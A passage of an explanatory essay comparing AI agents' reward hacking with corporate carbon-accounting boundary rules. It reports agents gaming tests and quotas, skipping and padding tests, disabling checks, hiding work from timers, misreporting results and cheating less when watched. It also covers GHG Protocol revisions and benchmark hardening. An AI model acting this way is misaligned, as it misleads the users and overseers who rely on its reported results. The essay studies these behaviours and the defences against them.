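In the other setting, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter, but there are too few valid ones to meet its quota. It can meet the quota by logging a colleague's sale, or one with a larger discount than the rules allow. This raises the count without any additional sales, by including ones that the rules exclude. This setting had some of the highest average rates of gaming in the suite. The rate dropped to nearly zero when the prompt explicitly told models not to exploit the loophole.

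That drop may mean that the models knew the sales were invalid and logged them until someone objected, or that the instruction cleared up a real doubt about which sales counted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that their settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely misbehaved, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour.

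Across all eight settings, Grok 4 gamed its task most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The newest models in the suite, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold. The researchers named the exact exploit in their instruction, which a company could seldom do in advance in a real deployment.

### Gains that a wider test does not confirm

Researchers can also look for boundary problems by giving the agent one measure and hiding a wider one. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, did this with agents that improve a program over 100 steps. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the full study in an appendix to *SpecBench*, their later benchmark for coding agents.

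The agents worked on 43 KernelBench tasks, where they could see how fast each piece of code ran by itself. The hidden measure was the speed of training a whole AI model with that code built in. On ten algorithm problems, they could see their results on some test cases but not on the full set. In the study, a result counts as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. 73.8 percent of the KernelBench results and 46.8 percent of the algorithm results met this definition.

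These percentages are much higher than the share of agents that altered the boundary. If an agent legitimately doubles the speed of code that accounts for 1 percent of training time, training takes only half a percent less time. Ordinary variation between runs could hide that gain, and the study would then record a hack. It would also record a hack if an agent tuned its algorithm too closely to the visible test cases, even without cheating.

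Some of the exploits the study mentions change the task being measured. An agent can switch off gradients, the quantities an AI model needs to learn, or write code that handles only a narrow range of input sizes. The code then runs fast but does less than the designer wanted, as happened when the CUDA-L1 model cut the batch size. But the overall rates mix these cases with harmless ones.

After 10 steps, the share of KernelBench tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden one. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. A boundary that was incomplete from the start would explain a gap but not its growth. The growth suggests that the real improvements came early and that agents increasingly found gains in later steps that appeared only on the visible measure.

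The study also tested whether agents would correct themselves. After a jump in the visible score, the researchers showed the agent its own history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. This lowered the hacking rate from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on KernelBench, but on the algorithm problems the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent. Triggering the review at random helped at one frequency but not at slightly higher or lower ones, so the method looks unreliable.

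The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest available at the end of 2025. All three developers have since released newer models.

*SpecBench* shows how large a gap can be even when nobody has moved the boundary. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the shortfall came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The developers had relied on a test collection that contains only valid programs, so the boundary had never included rejecting invalid ones. The delivery firm's equivalent is the 300 tonnes from suppliers that its target had always excluded.

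### Reports from practice

Reports from people who use agents in their work are weaker evidence, because nobody controlled the conditions and people publish the runs that surprised them. But they cover longer tasks and more natural instructions than most laboratory tests.

The clearest report is the blog post *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*. A developer asked Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, to build a C compiler and told it that its reward was passing tests divided by total tests. The agent could write its own tests. Within a day it passed all of those, but only about 80 percent of a harder set written by others. It then put several hard tests on a skip list and kept adding tests it could pass. It eventually reported passing 341 of 348 tests, or 98.0 percent, and called the result excellent.

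The seven unsolved tests evidently still counted in the total, so the skip list alone did not raise the score. The padding did. With seven failures among $N$ tests, the score is

$$1 - \frac{7}{N},$$

which is 93 percent for 100 tests, 98 percent for 348 and 99 percent for 700. The agent could keep approaching a perfect score without touching the compiler.

The developer had considered forbidding any change to the tests. Another AI system, Gemini, advised against this because some early tests would turn out to be wrong and need rewriting. The advice was sensible, and it meant that the agent had permission when it changed the tests, much as a company does when it picks a consolidation approach from the published list.

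When asked why it was skipping hard tests and adding new ones, the agent first answered that more tests gave better coverage of the language. After the developer told it to look at the totals and the skip list, it said it had been gaming the reward. This admission is weak evidence, because language models often agree with leading questions. The agent then proposed adding no tests until the skip list was empty, and it fixed the bugs. That is better evidence, because it shows the agent had been able to handle the hard tests all along.

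Another report, Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that finish too soon. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw them speculate in their written reasoning about which tests the evaluation would run. They wrote a couple of easy tests, passed them and declared the task done, without testing unusual inputs or meeting the real requirement. Fu quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, which calls a similar pattern "agentic laziness".

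Fu argues that this is not reward hacking, because the agents rewrote no official tests and exploited no loophole. It is also only a partial case of redefinition, because the agent replaces the user's requirement with a narrower one and measures its own progress against that, but does not change the official evaluation. The agent scores well for incomplete work if that evaluation is as shallow as it guessed, and fails if the evaluation is thorough. Fu gives no rates, but reports that the problem tends to get worse as models grow more capable, and that better training examples or forcing the agent to continue reduce it a good deal. That forcing agents to continue helps suggests that at least some of them could have done more.

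System cards from 2026 contain a few similar hints. One that covers Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions incidents involving disabled checks. Anthropic says these made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored and were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some independent goal. This is the most current evidence available, and it comes from real use. But the percentage is hard to compare with laboratory rates, because one long task can involve hundreds of completions and most completions give an agent no opportunity or reason to disable anything.

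*Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing them, which changes the set of tests that count. The model also sometimes reinterpreted a problem without telling the user, which can shrink the task being measured. This second-hand list of examples can establish that these things happened but not how often.

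### Intent and selection

Whether these agents are dishonest hardly matters to anyone who only wants a correct measurement. NIST, the American standards institute, takes this view of cheating in evaluations. It considers a test invalid if the solution violates what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. An agent's intent matters more for predicting what it will do next. An agent that is trying to escape measurement may be more likely than one with a fixed habit to look for a new gap after someone closes the old one.

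Training can produce this kind of habit without any plan to deceive. In the CUDA-L1 run, the model wrote several versions of each program, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Using several streams is an ordinary way to speed up a program, so the model would have used them in some versions for good reasons. If one version really ran 1.4 times as fast as the reference and another only appeared to run 18 times as fast, training favoured the second, whether or not the model understood the timer.

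Li and colleagues also showed the model earlier programs with their scores, favoring high-scoring ones, and asked it to work out why the best were fast. A false speedup could therefore both change the model through training and serve as an example for it to imitate. One of their remedies was to cap how much a single very high score could affect training.

Selection can also take place entirely outside the model. In *SpecBench*, a search program called AIDE repeatedly prompted a coding agent for a better C compiler. One attempt was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table of the right outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent wrote the table, apparently on purpose, but AIDE selected it using a simple rule that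 compared only visible scores. Storing answers doesn't change what a test counts, but the case shows that writing a solution and selecting it, which are usually hard to separate, can be done by different systems.

If selection matters this much, selecting on a better measure should reduce the problem. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. The system it describes rewrote the code that surrounds a language model, such as its search procedure and memory, and kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data that the agent could not see. Over eight days, the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks for graphics processors fell from 55 to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. Nobody had told the system to reduce hacking, and the language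 model stayed the same. However, a third of the results still failed the wider test.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training can also have the opposite effect. They compared four pairs of openly available models. One model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often than the other. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the weaker models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

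Some agents may still respond to what they expect the grader to see. Experiments in 2026 tested this with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one task, the model had to make a website's charts appear within 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to submit its work only if it succeeded. The automatic test of speed and appearance was switched off. In one run, the model met the time limit by basing the charts' colours on far fewer data points, which changed their appearance, and submitted the result. It had changed the functional unit, much as the CUDA-L1 model had.

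Such runs were rare, about 2 in 77. The researchers restarted this run from just before the decision and added a notice that the automatic test was running again, and the model stopped cheating. A notice that the test was still switched off had little effect, so the model's choice depended on whether anything would check the part it had changed, not on the reminder alone.

In a second task, the model had to write the check itself, as a program that examined every file in a project for a certain type of error and blocked any submission that contained one. The project already had 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model left them unfixed, typically by writing a check that covered only the files in the current submission. This is a clear case of redefinition, though it may sometimes have been an honest misreading, because many programmers set up such checks to examine only the files they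 are submitting. But the model did this less often when the prompt said a reviewer would inspect the check, and the drop was larger when the reviewer was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching script.

After OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had evaded the same kind of check, the researchers let it choose between two reviews of its work. One would look at a single harmless file, and the other would also run the check. The model almost always chose the narrow review, but after a run in which it had fixed the errors, it always chose the wide one. Its choice of boundary depended on what the wider review would reveal.

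Other results from the same experiments look less like planned deception. When the server was so busy that the speed measurements became unreliable, DeepSeek v4 Pro often concluded that its charts would be fast enough on a quieter machine and submitted them unverified. It submitted in 55 of 57 runs when told that the automatic test was running again, and in 73 of 96 runs without that announcement. In its reasoning, it treated a failed test as something to fix later. Several models also wrote misleading reports of their work, though their visible reasoning showed no plan to mislead. Training may have taught them to sound successful, or they may have had a plan that did not appear in the text.

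Fu draws on a distinction by OpenAI and Apollo Research between seeking reward and hacking it. A model seeks reward if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on that picture, and it hacks a reward if it exploits a loophole. Either can happen without the other. The programs with a second stream may have exploited a loophole out of habit, with no thought of a grader, while Fu's early stoppers catered to an imagined grader without exploiting anything. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have done both.

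For a designer, the practical difference is that warning DeepSeek v4 Pro about a working test stopped it from submitting the altered charts but not the unverified ones, although the test itself would have caught both.

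## How carbon-accounting rules fix the boundary

Companies set their accounting boundaries within published rules, some of which exist to stop a company from improving its figures by moving the boundary. The current rules in GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard date from 2004. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) gives two figures that suggest how widely they are used. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information in 2025 through CDP, a disclosure platform, and over 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or plan to adopt, IFRS S2, a financial-reporting standard that requires companies to measure emissions by the Corporate Standard.

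GHG Protocol is now revising the standard. A technical working group of 58 people from companies, consultancies, governments, universities and campaign groups debates each change, and an Independent Standards Board decides. The group holds frequent non-binding polls, many of them about whether to write "shall", "should" or "may". "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option, so a company can ignore a "should" and still claim to follow the standard.

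### One policy for the whole company

A joint venture shows how much the choice of consolidation approach matters. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, own a cement works that emits 1,000 tonnes a year. Alder owns 40 percent and runs the works. Birch owns 60 percent, directs the works' financial policies and includes the works in its accounts.

Alder counts 400 tonnes under equity share, nothing under financial control and 1,000 tonnes under operational control. Under the same three approaches, Birch counts 600 tonnes, 1,000 tonnes and nothing. The table shows the total that the two companies report as their own emissions for each pair of approaches they could choose.

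| | Birch: equity share | Birch: financial control | Birch: operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: equity share | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Alder: financial control | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Alder: operational control | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The sum is always right if both companies use the same approach, but if each picks the one that suits it best, neither counts any of the emissions. Each company chooses for itself, even though GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #12* (2026) acknowledge that partners have to use the same approach to avoid counting emissions twice or not at all.

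The main restraint is that a company must apply its chosen approach at every level of the organization, which Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2025) lists among the standard's requirements. Suppose Alder also owns 60 percent of a brickworks that emits 500 tonnes. Alder includes the brickworks in its financial accounts, but another company runs it. If Alder could choose an approach for each plant, it would use financial control for the cement works and operational control for the brickworks, and count no emissions from either. With one approach for both, it must count 700 tonnes under equity share, 500 under financial control or 1,000 under operational control.

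The rule therefore stops Alder from picking the best approach plant by plant, but not from picking the policy with the lowest total. In a poll of the subgroup on organizational boundaries, 10 of 18 members wanted to keep the rule and 5 wanted to let subsidiaries choose differently.

### Narrowing the choice

The GHG Protocol proposes to abolish the equity share approach, which only 2 percent of the companies that disclosed to CDP in 2023 used. Deciding what to do with the other two approaches is harder, and the working group considered options ranging from treating them as equals to making financial control compulsory.

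The case for a single approach is that readers could compare companies more easily. Financial control also ties the emissions boundary to the accounts, because under the proposed definition a company controls an operation if it consolidates the operation in its financial statements. Birch could then drop the cement works from its emissions only by also dropping the works' revenue and assets from its accounts, so it would give up more by redefining the boundary than it does now.

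Supporters of a choice of approach point out that companies have to satisfy several programmes with different rules. When GHG Protocol published its proposals in December 2025, the European Union's reporting standard prescribed financial control, while IFRS S2 allowed all three approaches. Financial control can also give an incomplete picture. Under it, Alder would leave out the kilns it operates, although it is probably in the best position to make them cleaner.

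The draft recommends financial control, plus a separate figure for anything else the company operates where that gives a fairer picture. As a compromise, it keeps operational control as an alternative. All 11 board members who took part in an October 2025 poll supported this direction, five of them with minor edits. But Alder would report the cement works separately from its inventory, so a target based on the inventory total would still exclude it. One member defended the separation, arguing that mixing the two kinds of control would make progress against existing targets hard to track.

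Members of the technical working group (TWG) also disagree about when a company should add the extra figure. An early draft recommended adding it when financial control *fails* to represent the company's emissions fairly. A later draft recommends adding it when doing so *enables* a fair representation. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026), one member considered the first version more objective and easier to audit. Another member had earlier argued for positive wording because companies would find a failure hard to demonstrate. In July 2026, 29 of 41 members supported the later version, some with edits, and 7 opposed it.

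A company that rejects the recommended approach would have to explain why. The draft also recommends, with the support of 31 of 38 members, that the company publish a comparison of what falls under its financial control and what falls under its operational control. This would help researchers find out whether companies choose boundaries to get low emissions totals. But the comparison covers entities, operations and assets, and a company might publish it without giving its emissions in tonnes.

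### Who is in control

Under GHG Protocol's current test, a company has operational control if it has full authority over operating policies. Companies told GHG Protocol that they found this test ambiguous. Under the proposed definition, a company has control if it has the power or practical ability to direct an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, especially those that affect emissions, whatever the legal arrangements. If several parties share that power, the one with the most counts the emissions.

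This could change the result for the delivery firm from earlier sections, which cut its own emissions by hiring a contractor with older vans. The firm does not count the vans now because the contractor has formal authority over them. But if the firm sets the routes, the delivery times and the type of van, and the contractor only supplies drivers, the firm might have the greatest practical ability to change the emissions. It would then have to count the vans, so hiring the contractor would not lower its total.

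The new definition leaves more room for argument. One member objected that operational control is hard to demonstrate without evidence such as proof of ownership. Another described cases in which one party sets the policies and a different party runs the site day to day. The working group considered a strictly objective definition but preferred to allow some judgement, backed by guidance. In July 2025 the board supported the revision by 11 votes to none, with one abstention.

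Leases raise the same question. Under the first option, a company would count a leased asset in scopes 1 and 2 if the asset appears on its balance sheet. Under the second, it would count any asset it has the right to use. The third would apply the balance-sheet test under financial control and the right-of-use test under operational control. In July 2026, the options received 13, 9 and 12 votes respectively, and 8 members abstained.

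The balance-sheet test is easier to apply consistently, but accounting rules exempt short-term and low-value leases. A delivery firm could keep its vans out of scopes 1 and 2 by using a series of short leases. The third option avoids this for companies that use operational control, but two companies with identical leases could then report different figures. One member asked whether a right to use an asset includes the ability to make it more efficient or change its energy supply, since the party that can reduce the emissions should ideally be accountable for them.

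### Making scope 3 compulsory

A company can currently follow the Corporate Standard, under which reporting scope 3 emissions is optional, or GHG Protocol's 2011 Scope 3 Standard. The Scope 3 Standard requires companies to account for all scope 3 emissions but lets them exclude activities if they disclose and justify the exclusions. The revision would merge the two standards and require every company to report at least 95 percent of its required scope 3 emissions. Required emissions are those within the minimum boundary that GHG Protocol sets for each category, such as business travel or purchased goods. Reporting emissions beyond that minimum would stay optional.

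Outsourcing an activity would then move its emissions to another part of the report instead of removing them. Emissions from the cement works that neither Alder nor Birch counted would reappear in their scope 3 figures, as 400 and 600 tonnes respectively. In July 2026, several members doubted this was enough for large emissions, because scope 3 may receive less scrutiny than scopes 1 and 2.

To apply a 95 percent rule, a company must also estimate its total required scope 3 emissions. If it estimates 300 tonnes and reports 285, it complies, but if the true total is 400 tonnes, it has reported only 71 percent. The draft lets companies estimate the total by any method, and even careful assessors often miss a large part of a supply chain. The working group wants to let small companies outside mandatory disclosure schemes report only their three most relevant categories, but the board had not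 considered this by December 2025.

Reporting emissions does not commit a company to reducing them. Many companies make that commitment through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which has validated targets for more than 10,000 companies. Under version 1 of its net-zero standard, a company needs a near-term scope 3 target if scope 3 makes up at least 40 percent of its emissions, and the target has to cover at least 67 percent of scope 3. After hiring the contractor, the delivery firm has 360 tonnes in scope 3, so its target has to cover about 241 of them. The firm could leave out all 60 tonnes from the contractor's vans and still comply. The minimum prevents a company from ignoring most of its supply chain, but the company can still choose which emissions to leave out.

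SBTi released Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026 (Watson, 2026, *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*). Companies can submit targets under it from early 2027, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. All companies need five-year targets for scopes 1 and 2, while long-term scope 3 targets are optional, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The consultancy G&A Institute adds that new thresholds, based on how material the emissions are, determine which companies must set scope 3 targets, and that SBTi will review all validated targets every five years.

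NewClimate Institute warns in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) that the new version's flexibility might make targets harder to compare, and that SBTi's approval might no longer distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements.

### Double counting and the purpose of scope 3

A tonne emitted by the contractor's vans belongs in the contractor's scope 1. It also belongs in the scope 3 figures of the delivery firm, the retailer whose parcels the vans carry, and the oil company that sold the fuel, so adding up the four reports would count the same tonne four times.

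Condon objects that scope 3 figures involve this double counting, depend on many judgement calls, and have an unclear purpose.

The usual reply to the first objection is that the overlap is intentional. Several companies can influence the same tonne of emissions, and scope 3 is meant to show each of them what it could influence. Nobody is supposed to add the reports together. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #6* (2026), a member makes a similar point about scope 1, that corporate inventories are not intended to be added up into national ones.

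This reply works for scope 3, but not for the 2,000 tonnes that Alder and Birch could report between them as their own direct emissions. It also doesn't settle who deserves credit for an improvement. If the contractor switched to zero-emission vans, all four companies could correctly report 60 tonnes less, but they could not each claim to have caused a separate 60-tonne reduction.

The objection about judgement is harder to answer. The proposed 95 percent rule would replace a vague duty to justify exclusions with a number, but companies would still use their own estimates to show they had met it.

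In the draft revision, the standard is meant both to help companies manage their emissions and to make their reports more comparable. These aims can conflict. In a debate about scope 1 categories, one member observed that comparison requires every company to use the same categories, whereas a company that wants to cut emissions may do better with its own. The same probably applies to scope 3. A rough estimate may be enough for the delivery firm to see that its suppliers matter more than its depot, but not enough to rank the firm against a competitor.

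### Leaving small things out

The current standard lets a company exclude sources from its inventory if it discloses and justifies each exclusion, but sets no limit on the size of these exclusions. Some members of the working group were concerned that inventories could be missing significant sources.

GHG Protocol therefore proposes capping exclusions at 1 percent each for scopes 1 and 2 and 5 percent for required scope 3. Each cap applies to a scope's total exclusions, so companies cannot avoid it by splitting sources. Separate caps also matter because a single 5 percent cap on the delivery firm's original 400 tonnes would let it omit 20 tonnes, or half of its depot's emissions, while a 1 percent cap on its own 100 tonnes lets it omit only one tonne.

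The 2004 edition advises against such thresholds, warning that they can lead to underestimates and save little work. The proposal is circular in the same way as cut-off criteria in life-cycle assessment, since companies would have to estimate all their emissions to justify leaving some out. Two of the 11 board members who voted opposed the proposal, and one objection was that a company that has estimated all its emissions might as well report them.

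GHG Protocol argues that a 100 percent rule would be impossible to defend in an audit, because an auditor who found one forgotten source, however tiny, would have to conclude that the company had broken the standard. A small allowance also lets companies keep their least reliable estimates out of public reports. The omitted emissions are left out of targets too, but at 1 percent this hardly matters.

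In July 2026, a member warned that companies would have a loophole if they could apply the thresholds before setting their organizational boundary. For example, a group's operations might emit 1,000 tonnes, of which 400 fall inside the boundary. One percent of the total is 10 tonnes, which is 2.5 percent of the 400 tonnes the company reports. GHG Protocol's staff replied that a company has to set the boundary before it considers exclusions. Several members thought the text should make the order clearer, and one suggested a decision tree.

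### Recalculating the base year

A company usually measures its progress against a base year. If its boundary has changed since then, the comparison is misleading, so the standard requires it to recalculate its base-year emissions after significant structural changes, such as buying or selling a business. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) state that the purpose is to make changes in reported emissions reflect real changes, not just changes in what the boundary includes.

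When a company buys an operation, it adds that operation's past emissions to its own base year. If the delivery firm buys a rival that emitted 30 tonnes in the base year and emits 25 now, its base rises from 100 to 130 tonnes and its current figure rises from 100 to 125. The firm reports a fall of about 4 percent; without the adjustment, it would report a rise of 25 percent. When a company sells an operation, it subtracts that operation's past emissions from its base year, so it can't present the sale itself as a reduction.

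Outsourcing works similarly, except that the emissions move between scopes. The firm's own vans emitted 50 tonnes on the routes it later gave to the contractor.

| | Original base year | Recalculated base year | After outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own emissions | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Suppliers' emissions | 300 | 350 | 360 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 410 |

Compared with the original base, the firm's own emissions appear to have halved. The recalculated base correctly shows that they have not changed and that its suppliers' emissions have risen by 10 tonnes. Recalculating the base for the firm's switch to financial control, which drops the depot, would likewise reduce the base to 60 tonnes and the apparent saving to zero.

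The 2004 edition does not require a company to recalculate its base year for outsourcing if it reports the outsourced emissions in scope 2 or 3, because those emissions are still in its inventory. But if they move to scope 3, a target that covers only scopes 1 and 2 would show a false reduction. The working group wants to fix this by applying such shifts to the base year too. In August 2026, 19 of 36 members wanted to make this a requirement, 11 preferred a recommendation and 3 opposed it.

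Whether the rule works could depend on a question the draft had not yet settled. One member asked whether a company should move its historical emissions as first calculated, or recalculate the base year as if the contractor had already been doing the work. The table uses the first method. Under the second, the firm would add 60 tonnes to its suppliers' base figure instead of 50, giving 360, and the effect of the contractor's older vans would no longer be visible.

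Companies need to recalculate only for significant changes. The proposed guideline sets the threshold at no more than 5 percent of the scope concerned, which 24 of 35 members supported. Suppose that each year for five years, the delivery firm outsources routes that account for 4 tonnes of its emissions. Each change is below 5 percent of the original 100 tonnes, but together they remove a fifth of those emissions from the firm's own total. The existing standard is meant to cover cumulative changes like this, and GHG Protocol's staff agreed that this may need to be clearer in the new draft.

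Testing each scope separately can also produce false reductions. If a company with 100 tonnes in scope 1 and 3,000 in scope 3 brings work that emits 50 tonnes in-house, without changing how it is done, its total emissions stay the same. Those 50 tonnes are half of scope 1, so the company raises its scope 1 base to 150. But they are under 2 percent of scope 3, too little to trigger a recalculation, so that base stays at 3,000 while the current figure falls to 2,950. The company then reports a 50-tonne reduction that did not occur. One member objected that recalculating only one of the affected scopes would be inconsistent, but 26 of 36 members supported the separate tests as a requirement or a recommendation.

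Sometimes the old data don't exist, for example when a company buys a business that never measured its emissions. The draft then recommends estimating them, such as by scaling a recent inventory back in line with revenue. The company could also choose a new base year or, as a last resort, acknowledge that it has not recalculated. A new base year could erase a record of rising emissions, so all 34 members who voted wanted companies to report the change and the reason for it, and 23 of them wanted to make this compulsory. The draft also advises companies with very uncertain data to estimate base-year emissions on the low side, because a base that is too high exaggerates later reductions.

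Recalculation can erase real emissions cuts along with false ones. If the delivery firm cuts its depot's emissions from 40 tonnes to 20 and then sells the depot, all 40 tonnes leave the base year and the 20-tonne cut disappears from the comparison. Members also complained about the cost, since auditors may have to check the new figures.

Ratios need a similar rule. If the delivery firm divided the emissions of its own vans by all the parcels it sold, including those the contractor delivered, its emissions per parcel would fall with every route it outsourced. The draft requires the numerator and denominator of such a ratio to have the same boundary, and 31 of 35 members supported this.

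### Two figures for the same electricity

For purchased electricity, the GHG Protocol has companies report two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for, which it can support with certificates from a source such as a wind farm.

A warehouse that uses 100 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 40 tonnes. If its owner buys wind certificates for all of that power, its market-based emissions are zero. The certificates may help pay for new wind farms, but if they come from a wind farm that would have produced the same power anyway, the market-based figure falls by 40 tonnes without any change in actual emissions. The location-based figure stays at 40 tonnes until the warehouse uses less power or the grid gets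 cleaner, so a reader who sees both figures can tell that the reduction came from buying certificates.

The company can still put the more flattering number in its advertisements. It may also match its consumption with power produced at another time, for example by using solar certificates to cover a night shift. Hourly matching would prevent this by requiring clean generation in the same hour as the consumption. NewClimate Institute criticizes SBTi for not requiring a move to hourly matching in its new standard.

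Companies have proposed market-based methods for aviation fuel, steel, shipping and other goods bought from common pools, where nobody can trace a particular batch to its source. The GHG Protocol does not currently allow these methods in scope 1 or scope 3. If it did, the delivery firm might buy a certificate for clean fuel that someone else burned and subtract the emissions of its own vans from its reported total.

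### Outside assurance

An outside auditor can check whether a company has followed its stated accounting rules. This should catch missing sites, wrong calculations and a base year that the company failed to recalculate, but it does not stop the company from choosing a convenient boundary that the rules permit. An auditor could approve the delivery firm's 60 tonnes after the switch to financial control, provided the firm disclosed the new approach and treated its base year correctly.

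The Corporate Standard does not require assurance, and the working group is divided over whether the new standard should mention it. In June 2026, 17 of 36 members wanted no mention of it and 16 disagreed. Supporters of leaving it out argued that assurance falls outside accounting and already has its own standards. Opponents replied that rules alone do not make figures credible, and that companies reporting voluntarily need guidance. In July, members added that regulators increasingly demand assurance, so a standard that omits it could fall behind common practice.

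Even if a company hires an auditor, readers may not learn the result. A member asked in July whether a company could withhold a negative opinion, and GHG Protocol's staff said this may be possible in voluntary reporting. The draft text would have companies disclose whether they obtained assurance, at what level and with what opinion. Of 40 members, 11 wanted to require this disclosure, 11 to recommend it and 3 to make it optional, while 15 preferred not to address it. Thirty-two of 39 members also rejected a provision that would have companies explain why they had not obtained assurance.

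### One standard with ISO

GHG Protocol and ISO agreed in September 2025 to develop their standards together. The July 2026 plan combines the Corporate Standard, the rules for scopes 2 and 3, and new rules on market instruments into a single standard under both names. The partners expect to hold a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the fourth quarter of 2028. In December 2025, GHG Protocol had still hoped to consult in mid-2026 and publish by the end of 2027. GHG Protocol attributes the delay mainly to the partnership, because ISO has its own procedures. For ISO to adopt the text, two thirds of the permanent members of the responsible committee must support it, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

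The new standard will have at least two parts, one on general requirements and the physical inventory and one on actions and market instruments. It would extend the side-by-side principle from electricity to the whole report, so a company would publish separate statements of its physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the effects of its actions. The working group on market instruments is still deciding how to structure these statements and what they may include.

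Keeping the statements apart would stop a company from using a certificate or a project elsewhere to lower its physical total. The statement on actions could also show effects that fall outside the boundary. If the delivery firm hired the contractor, the statement would show an increase of 10 tonnes, whoever owns the vans. But to calculate that effect, someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a company that makes its own estimate has an interest in the result.

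Companies also have a say in the rules. Employees of Duke Energy, Procter & Gamble and the cement maker JSW Cement attended working-group meetings in the summer of 2026, as did people from the Sierra Club and the Rainforest Alliance. Companies know which rules are workable, but they also have to report under whatever the group recommends. In October 2026, a coalition of civil society organizations published principles for writing corporate standards, which call for balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. World Resources Institute welcomed the principles in its *STATEMENT* (2026). The institute convenes GHG Protocol together with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies.

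## Which boundary rules carry over to AI objectives

Carbon accountants wrote their boundary rules for companies, and nobody seems to have tried them on AI agents. But developers of AI benchmarks face a similar problem, and several published redesigned tests in 2026 after agents had exploited older ones. We infer that some of their fixes resemble the carbon rules, and this comparison helps us judge what each carbon rule would prevent an agent from doing and how the rule would probably fail.

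### Keeping the scorer out of reach

A company chooses its own consolidation approach from a published list, but a developer can deny an agent that choice by writing the timer, tests and scoring program and keeping them where the agent can't edit them. This stops the agent from redefining what its objective counts. In RewardHackingAgents, locking the scorer cut the share of episodes with compromised scores from half to zero, though this result follows partly from the experiment's design.

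Some agents try to change the measurement. *SOL-ExecBench* reports that 134 submissions, 3.3 percent of the total, replaced functions used for timing or comparing results. The benchmark's evaluation program now checks before and after each run that the original functions are still in place.

The developer has to protect everything that enters the score. In KernelBench, for example, an agent can raise its score by slowing down the reference program as well as by speeding up its own. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to attack the benchmark. One attacker slowed down the reference program and achieved a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

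An agent that can't move a boundary may still be able to see where the boundary is. KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which are usually all positive numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 exploited this in a task that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The model's program returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, for a reported speedup of 374 times, and did the calculation for any other dimensions.

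Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. In 35 of the 250 problems, at least one program that had passed the standard test failed a hidden test, though some of the failures were ordinary numerical errors. The hidden tests use four fixed transformations, which future models could learn to anticipate.

### One rule for what belongs to the agent

GHG Protocol wants to narrow the choice of consolidation approaches. The AI counterpart is a single rule that states whose work counts. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets such a rule for programs that run on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A submission earns credit for speed only if the evaluator can attribute the running time to the submitted program on the chip. The program may not pass its task to an existing library routine or to the computer's CPU.

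This stops an agent from taking credit for somebody else's code or moving work off the timed device. Agents do attempt the second. *SOL-ExecBench* flagged 589 submissions (14.5 percent) for exploits, and 100 of them hid work on untimed streams, as the CUDA-L1 model did.

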